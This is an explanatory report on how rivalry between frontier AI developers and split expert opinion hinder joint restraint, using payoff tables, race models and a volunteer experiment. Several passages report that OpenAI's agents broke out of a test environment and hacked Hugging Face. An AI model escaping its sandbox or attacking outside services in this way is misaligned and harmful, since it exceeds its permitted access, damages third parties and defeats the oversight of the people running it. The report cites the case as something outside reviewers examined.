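# Competition between AI developers and divided opinion about AI as obstacles to joint action on AI risk

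## Rival developers, opposed camps and the forms joint action can take

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese companies are close behind. Many people who work at frontier developers, including some chief executives, say publicly that AI could do great harm if its capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control it, but the companies continue to build more capable models.

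Risky AI development is commonly explained by race dynamics, in which each developer moves faster or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. The usual remedy is coordination, in which several parties act and each depends on the others to do their part. Coordination can range from sharing information to jointly halting development. It also needs some agreement on what the problem is, but people disagree sharply about what AI can do, whom it harms and whether anyone should slow it down.

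### Why a cautious developer may race

Suppose two ferry companies serve the same crossing. In fog, both captains would rather go at half speed, but passengers prefer the faster boat and neither captain can see what the other is doing, so both go at full speed. Each company gets about as many passengers as it would have if both had slowed down, but the risk of a collision is higher.

People at frontier developers describe their own position in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", which said that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done elegantly, but that development continues without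 a coordinated global slowdown. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is willing to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it.

Martin calls this a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The label is a little loose. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a developer would keep going at full speed even if it were certain that its rival had slowed down. A developer that lacked only that certainty would slow down too, and the results of formal models of AI races depend on this difference.

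The losses a developer fears are partly financial. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown. Axios reports that American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

Experts outside the companies also take the problem seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. On average the specialists gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage.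 When they assumed that governments and companies took pragmatic countermeasures, competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent. These figures are expert judgements, not observations of how developers behave.

### What developers and states could do together

The table runs from the easiest form of joint action to the hardest.

| Form | What participants do | What each gives up |
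|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Tell rivals or a common body when a model misbehaves or a safeguard fails | Some secrecy and reputation, and perhaps legal protection |
| Common safety tests | Put every new model through the same tests before release | Sole control of the release date, and some confidentiality |
| Limits on the speed of development | Cap how fast capability grows, for instance by restricting computing power or automated research | Earlier revenue, and part of any lead |
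| A full pause | Stop some or all training or release of more capable models for a time | Revenue and momentum, and for the leader possibly the lead itself |

The forms of joint action further down the table are harder because they demand a greater sacrifice and make each party more dependent on the others. A company that publishes an account of its own failure helps even if no rival does the same, because rivals can fix the same weakness. Martin cites one such post-mortem, in which two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A company that pauses alone may achieve very little, since the others can carry on.

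A developer can test its models alone, but rivals have little reason to trust the results unless an outsider has seen how the developer got them. One proposal is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

People often confuse pacing with a pause, the two hardest forms of joint action. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training or release of more capable models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. A company would give up far less under such a slowdown than under a pause. But a slowdown is harder to define, because there is no agreed measure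 of the speed of AI progress, and without one a participant cannot tell whether a rival is keeping to the limit. Martin thinks an indefinite pause is impractical, because people in the industry widely assume that somebody will build whatever can be built.

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that binds only if named others do the same. It is meant to remove the fear of being the only one to slow down. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, expects any slowdown to raise antitrust issues.

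Some critics would object to the harder measures even if everyone complied. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor name three features that make a government measure "extraordinary": it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, it burdens people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They ask for stronger justification the more of these features a measure has. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and control over which models a company may release as severe. By the same criteria, incident reporting is milder still, because it responds to something that has already happened, and a compulsory pause would need much stronger justification. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a leading company or industry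 shapes the rules to serve its own interests. For example, a limit on newcomers' models would benefit the leading companies whether or not it improved safety.

### The camps

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that slowing it does more harm than good. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the most prominent accelerationist. Fortune (2023) quotes his manifesto: "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He reasons that AI will prevent deaths, so any delay lets people die. His wider case is that AI will bring growth and abundance. A hostile Common Dreams article, *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, reports that he was still predicting a "massive jobs boom" in 2026. Rao (2026), however, defends pacing on accelerationist grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, under the motto that slow AI is smooth AI and smooth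 AI is fast AI.

The catastrophe-focused camp worries most that advanced AI will cause mass harm or escape human control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who represents its most worried members, thinks "Pacing the Frontier" is far too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed this way about a bridge would close it at once. He also doubts that security measures could contain a machine able to improve itself. Mowshowitz shares the fear and would have gone somewhat further than the statement, but he endorsed it as correct and approved of its vague wording because it let more people sign. Many researchers have milder worries of this kind. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction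 or something similarly severe at 5 per cent.

The present-harms camp gives priority to the damage AI does now: bias, job loss, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell set out this position in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the largest models. They objected that the letter left out exploited workers, data taken without consent and the few companies gaining power, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do. They wanted regulation, beginning with compulsory disclosure of training data and model designs. Bender was still critical when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her calling the companies' warnings part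 of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

A fourth view comes mainly from Narayanan and Kapoor, who set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet. They argue that a new AI method changes society only after people have turned it into products and organisations have rearranged their work around them, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative and worry more about inequality, job losses and concentrated power. They recommend resilience, by which they mean making society better able to absorb and recover from harm wherever it starts. But in September 2026 Narayanan wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI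 without people, could break human control, and that regulators would do better to target that loop than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

### Two meanings of "sceptic"

Commentators call members of several of these camps "AI sceptics", but the term covers two positions with different implications for joint action. A capability sceptic doubts that AI is or will soon be as powerful as claimed. A benefit sceptic accepts that AI is powerful but doubts that it will do people good. Both might tell a pollster that they expect little from AI, but only the benefit sceptic has reason to fear the next model's power and to want a pause because of it. Axios' reporters describe the campaign for a slowdown as once led by "AI skeptics", among others, although people who want to slow AI down often do so because they think it is powerful.

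The DAIR authors combine the two doubts, holding that companies exaggerate what their systems can do and that the systems do harm anyway. Narayanan, who fits neither description, told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), "We're not AI skeptics." Some readers had come round to his and Kapoor's view because a new OpenAI model disappointed them, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) the two told these readers that they had possibly not quite understood that view. The philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He accepts that capabilities are rising fast and questions only how quickly and how far superhuman AI would transform the world.

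### Two claims, and what would test them

Some argue that competition prevents restraint because developers or states that would prefer a slower or safer course expect their rivals to press on. Executives' statements are weak evidence for this, since blaming rivals also excuses their own companies. The DAIR statement rejects that excuse and describes the race as a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive". Better evidence would be a developer that cut its testing short after a rival's release, or one that held back once it was assured that its rivals would too. The claim would be weaker if a developer slowed down alone and kept its customers, or if one with a long lead hurried anyway, which would suggest some motive other than fear of rivals.

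The pressure may also be uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that when a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the fault and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas the harms of social media are hard to attribute to any one product. Competition should therefore erode safety most where blame is hardest to assign. They expect less of a race between countries than the rhetoric suggests, at least over civilian accidents, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not produce an arms race. RAND (2026), the American policy research organisation, divides the national contest into five separate races and subtracts the harm from accidents and misuse when it measures AI's value, so a careful country might come out ahead. Neither argument covers a company that expects one decisive lead to settle the whole contest.

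The other claim is that divided opinion prevents a common response. Ordinary disagreement is not enough to establish this, and it differs from polarisation, in which opinion gathers at opposite ends or lines up with party identity. A partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties giving the same answer. It can be wide even when most supporters of both parties agree. If 80 per cent of one party's supporters and 60 per cent of the other's want a law, for example, the gap is 20 points. The claim would gain support if bills with broad public backing failed on party-line votes, or if one expert camp blocked a measure because another had proposed it. Continued passage of AI laws across party lines would weaken the claim, as would the failure of measures that every camp favoured.

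Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the expert camps is unlikely to work, and their reason is hard to answer. Keeping powerful models in few hands might contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power, which is the danger they fear most. Spreading the models widely disperses power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A halfway measure could leave both camps worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider transparency helpful on either view, and the DAIR authors and several signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" also want more of it. But the DAIR authors want to see training data, while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants the public to know how fast AI is advancing and how companies use unreleased models internally. A bridging strategy, which aims to win support for the same action from camps that otherwise disagree, has to specify which documents a company would hand over.

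Agreement between the camps may not be enough to produce action. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor listed transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides of the expert debate supported, and found no concrete federal action on any of them. They blamed accumulated vetoes and procedures, which they said had weakened the United States government.

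## Working out what kind of race it is

Whether developers can slow down together depends partly on what kind of race they are in. They may lack only assurance that their rivals would slow down too, or they may be in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better to keep racing even with that assurance. A small table of payoffs is enough to tell the two cases apart.

### How much trust restraint needs

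Two developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers are illustrative, and each is the value of an outcome to the developer making the choice, counting its profit, standing and own share of the danger.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 10 | 1 |
| Developer races | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the developer thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p on average, and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p. The two are equal when p is 0.6, and restraint is worth more when p is higher. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or restrain itself will race, because racing is worth 6 on average and restraint only 5.5. Its rival may reason the same way, and then both get 4, although both would prefer the 10 they would each get if both restrained themselves.

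If the lone racer's payoff rises from 8 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 4 + 8p. Restraint would match that only if p were 3, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. A developer would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, because it would get 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back.

Game theorists call the game with the 8 a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the other goes after the hare. The game with the 12 is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance can be enough to get restraint in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty for racing.

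If its rival races, a developer loses 3 by restraining itself, because it gets 1 instead of the 4 it would get by racing too. If its rival shows restraint, it gains 2 by doing the same, because it gets 10 instead of the 8 it would get by racing alone. The trust threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. If racing alone gave 9, the threshold would be 0.75, and at 9.9 it would be about 0.97. Reducing the loss to a developer left behind lowers the threshold. If restraint alone gave 3 instead of 1, a one-in-three chance of the rival's restraint would be enough.

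The trust a developer needs in each rival rises quickly when there are more than two developers. Suppose a developer has five rivals, is 90 per cent sure that each will hold back, and would be harmed as much by one racing rival as by five. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 59 per cent, slightly below the threshold for holding back itself.

Some executives describe a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, starts from this exchange. These answers are weak evidence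 of a stag hunt, since an executive who planned to exploit a rival's pause would have good reason to say the same thing.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his reason: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." In the table's terms, Bessent puts p close to zero and the payoff from pausing alone very low. He did not say what the United States should do if China did pause, and only that answer would distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

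*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. It says that because joint restraint is so much better than a joint race, states could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect. But the trust required also depends on the payoff from racing alone. In the table, raising that payoff from 8 to 9.9 raises the trust required from 60 to 97 per cent, even though the gap between joint restraint and a joint race stays at 6. The threshold falls when racing alone is also dangerous for the racer. So the argument holds for a government that thinks it could lose control of what it builds, but not for one that is confident of controlling a superintelligence and winning outright, which would be playing a different game.

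Trust also depends on what the developer itself does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no actor is guaranteed to race and that each is substantially less likely to race if the other refrains. This is its reply to the objection that racing is safer if the opponent will race anyway. A government that treats its opponent's racing as inevitable may therefore bring it about. The paper cites as evidence that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download them. This evidence dates from mid-2025 and applies more to states than to companies, whose own staff described intense competitive pressure a year later.

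### A race that rewards cutting corners

The danger of racing is an assumption in the payoff table. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the danger comes from the competitors' own choices.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

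A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They solve the model under three information conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The result is simplest when capabilities are public, and its derivation is short when there are two teams.

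Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower must make up the whole of the leader's lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead. If it does that and wins, its AI works with a probability of about s − lead, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

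s − lead = s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s = lead/e. If the leader were any safer than this, the follower would undercut it and win. If the leader were any less safe, it would be running a risk it did not need to run. It therefore settles on lead/e, or on total safety if lead/e is more than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
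|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader's AI works with probability 0.4, so a follower that stays behind gets half of that, 0.2. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which would also be worth about 0.2, so it has no reason to try.

Only the enmity differs between the three rows; the lead is the same. This is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Having fewer teams also helps when capabilities are public. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability.

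Trust in the payoff table's sense does not help in this model. Even if a follower knew the leader would take every precaution, it would take fewer itself whenever the lead was smaller than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues use "building trust" to mean lowering the enmity itself, which changes the payoffs.

These results are based on the assumption that the race has a finish line and that the developer with the highest score is certain to cross it first. This fits the industry of 2026 poorly, because several companies sell competing models at the same time and the one in second place still earns money. It could fit better if AI takes over AI research, since a small lead might then grow too large to close. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI was beginning to accelerate its own development and that OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern".

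### When more information raises the risk

Openness about capabilities sounds like an obvious remedy for mutual suspicion, yet in this model it often makes things worse. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
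| Capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When neither team knows anything about either team's skill, both choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains little, because the gap in skill is probably bigger than the cut. But the cut makes its AI more dangerous in every race it would have won anyway. In the upper row, this is enough to make both teams choose complete safety.

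A team that learns only its own capability cuts corners if it finds it is weak. The danger then comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. When everyone knows both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, however skilled the teams are. Two excellent teams that discover they are equally capable take no precautions. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public information is the most dangerous condition. The lower row shows the exception Armstrong and colleagues found. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, though knowing neither is safest.

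In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which better performance raises a competitor's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes a large difference to that chance, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities reduces competition if the competitors turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut corners on safety if they turn out to be close.

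Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the work, describes Armstrong's model as the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite and the slightest advantage decides the winner. It finds that publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, public information is often safer because most competitors can see that cutting corners would gain them little, whereas competitors who know only their own capability cannot tell where they stand and keep taking risks.

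The draft also questions the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the losers' safety also counts, the danger grows for most plausible ways of weighting it. Losers tend to be the less capable competitors, which cut more corners, and everyone has a reason to rely on the others' precautions. This version is closer to the present industry, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face before any developer had won the race.

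Information about rivals' AI capabilities is currently somewhere between private and public. Anyone can test a rival's released models, but outsiders can only guess at the ones a company still uses only internally. AI progress also looks noisy, since it depends on computing power, algorithms and management decisions whose results nobody can predict exactly. That favours the later model's more optimistic conclusion about openness, unless a feedback loop in AI research makes small leads decisive.

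The results above concern information about how capable a rival is, but sharing the capability itself works differently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, three developers race through takeoff, a period of rapid advance towards far more powerful AI, in 18 months. A common rule on how much research they may do would lengthen this to 69 months. Restraint by one developer would not slow the race at all, since the others would still gain as much from speeding up. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, however, they would all slow to the coordinated pace without any rule, because nobody could get ahead. The leading companies do not publish this way, and doing so would also give the findings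 to people outside the race.

### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, the leader always wins, and the follower matters only as a threat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the follower act. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period either can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both lose 1 if there is a disaster.

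Suppose a laggard expects to lose if it does nothing, which gives it a payoff of −e, where e is its enmity. Rushing out a risky version would give it a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 per cent chance of losing without a disaster. The gamble is worth −0.2 − 0.5e, which is better than −e if enmity is above 0.4. If the laggard is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, and the risk of disaster is the same, enmity has to be above 0.8.

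The full model gives much the same results. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is close enough to have a real chance cuts corners. If it draws level, the shared danger falls, because the laggard can then hope to win without taking that risk. A close race can therefore be safer in this model, unlike in Armstrong's, where it is the dangerous case.

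Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, and both states always deploy their most powerful version as long as the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Just above 17 per cent the laggard may hold back, and above about 20 per cent the leader may as well. A safety improvement that lowered the chance of disaster from just above 17 per cent to just below it would raise the overall risk, because the laggard would no longer hold back. Once a technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the danger.

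The laggard's gamble depends on there being a single prize, and on losing it being nearly as bad as a disaster. Rivalry between states can fit that description, and Bessent's remark is an example of high enmity. Most companies have less to lose, because one that comes second keeps its customers and can try again with its next model. A company that would go out of business unless it caught up would be closer to the single-prize case. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used a stylised experiment, also linked unsafe choices to being behind, though in an exploratory analysis.

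### Races in which rivals watch each other

Each competitor in Armstrong's model chooses once and never sees whether its rival slows down, whereas real developers can respond to each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. A wider gap makes the disaster more likely, or at least no less likely.

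The kind of race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as an effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens companies that race from a safe starting point. In one of their examples, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. The boundaries between the kinds of race are then at hazards of 0.5 and 1.

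Below 0.5, both companies race. Each earns more when both race than when both pace themselves, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The companies gain nothing by coordinating, although the public might benefit if they did. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and say that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies cared about the wider damage.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the companies are in a stag hunt. Both do better if both pace themselves, but a company facing a rival that always races should race too. The loss from misplaced trust can be small. At a hazard of 0.9, a slight leader that slows down for a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. When the hazard is above 1, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its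 rival never does.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's models only after deployment, with a fixed delay. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. If a company doing safety research moves at half speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. At intermediate hazards, companies keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, both would still prefer to pace themselves, but each has an incentive to cheat, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. An embedded evaluator who reported on internal models could shorten the delay and make the race a stag hunt again.

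Frontier developers normally have unreleased models, so the version with a delay is more realistic. The restriction to two companies fits less well, because the required trust rises quickly with the number of rivals.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model but can make a race worse in Stafford's. The two results are compatible because faster research means that a company keeping pace with it gives up less growth, while a state tempted to rush out a powerful weapon runs less risk if the research has made that weapon safer.

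Doubt about whether a rival is willing to stop matters as well as doubt about its progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give each company a rival that may be rational or may be of a type that never stops. If a company thinks its rival is too unlikely to be rational, it never stops either, and the race is certain to end in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust that the rival is rational, both companies may stop together or both may race for ever, but neither will stop first. At high levels, a company does better by stopping first whenever its rival would otherwise be too likely to keep racing, so the chance that two rational companies race for ever shrinks as trust rises.

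Faster detection can make companies either more or less likely to stop in this setting. It reassures a company that is thinking of stopping first, since a rational rival will soon see it and follow. But it also means a company loses little by continuing until it sees its rival stop, and if both companies wait, neither stops. In one example, each company gives its rival only an 8 per cent chance of being rational. Rational companies can still agree to stop together if the average delay in noticing a stop is above about 2.3 periods. With delays between roughly 2.3 and 0.6 periods they never stop, and with shorter delays stopping first becomes worthwhile. An 8 per cent chance can be enough only because racing is so deadly in the example.

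These results assume that a company that stops can never start again and that stopping removes any further danger. Neither assumption fits a pause in training, because the company can resume and it keeps models that may themselves be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger outlasts the race, the effect of risk can reverse. Companies already facing a severe background risk have less future profit to protect, so they race for longer.

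### Warnings that rivals do not believe

The competitors in all these models know how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree about it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives reasons to doubt the common hope that a frightening incident would bring them together. In its model, a limited disaster makes everyone expect more damage from a catastrophe, but a developer that gets almost nothing for second place is still under nearly as much pressure to deploy first. Some developers would even speed up, depending on how they rated themselves against their rivals. The disaster slows the race only if it is bad enough to make governments and companies change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm. Like Armstrong's, this conclusion depends on a winner-takes-all race, and the present market is not one.

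*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) is about warnings that come from a competitor. In the model, two developers each have a private system for detecting dangerous capabilities. Each decides whether to fund an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A developer that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and the rival knows this.

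An invented example shows roughly how much the suspicion weakens a warning. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious danger at 10 per cent, and an honest rival would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. A warning should then raise the developer's estimate to 50 per cent. But if the developer thinks there is an even chance that its rival would have given the warning whatever the evidence, the estimate should rise only to about 16 per cent, which may not be enough to justify an expensive safety project.

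In the model, developers set their risk threshold for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A developer can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look most severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

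These results depend on suspicion of whoever gives the warning, an assumption that fits today's AI industry well. Axios observes that AI companies have spent years warning about their technology while the business of building it grew enormously. Members of the present-harms camp, such as Emily Bender, have long treated the warnings as advertising. The assumption fits less well where outsiders have examined the evidence, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in. A company that reports its own model's misbehaviour is also easier to believe than one that says AI in general is becoming dangerous, because the report goes against the company's interests. But to let a rival check the evidence, a company would have to give that rival, or an evaluator they both trust, access to models and test records that it normally keeps secret.

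## Checking whether competition changes what developers do

Race models predict that a developer takes more risk when a rival is close. Ideally, researchers would observe the same developer twice, once with a rival just behind it and once without. They can't arrange that for a frontier developer, so they have studied paid volunteers and role-playing games instead. Since the summer of 2026, they have also had real decisions to examine, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed some of their work without waiting for the other.

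### A race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced one other participant for "technological supremacy". In every round, both simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

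Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. If both companies were safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both were unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the safe one earned 0.6. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

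Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The table shows average earnings in a nine-round race under these rules, and how often participants chose unsafe development from the second round onwards.

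| Maximum risk of a setback | Each earns if both are always safe | Each earns if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the 10 per cent group, two reckless companies did slightly better than two careful ones, so the participants had nothing to gain by restraining each other. Participants in the other two groups had a great deal to gain but still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

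The prize helps to explain why, because a single unsafe choice is enough to win all 100 points against a rival that stays safe for all nine rounds. Even in the 90 per cent group, that one choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so it is worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Followers in Armstrong's race model are similarly tempted to be slightly less careful than the leader.

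Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting their data, and both were wrong. They expected participants to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they raced, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. It made more unsafe choices than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant. People from South Africa made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

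The findings about rivalry come from analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The clearest finding is that participants tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival made one. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. But in the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, this effect was not quite statistically significant.

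The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both companies had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn an even chance into about 57 per cent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. When a participant had just made an unsafe choice, the direction reversed, and being ahead was associated with more unsafe choices. A participant's position also partly results from earlier choices, since unsafe development moves a company ahead. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, and only slight support to the idea that falling behind causes it.

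Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, the best strategy was always to choose unsafe development. At 60 per cent it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 per cent it was to start safe and then copy. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern of the participants' choices, but fitted them best with a large amount of random behaviour added. Copying is therefore one possible explanation for those choices.

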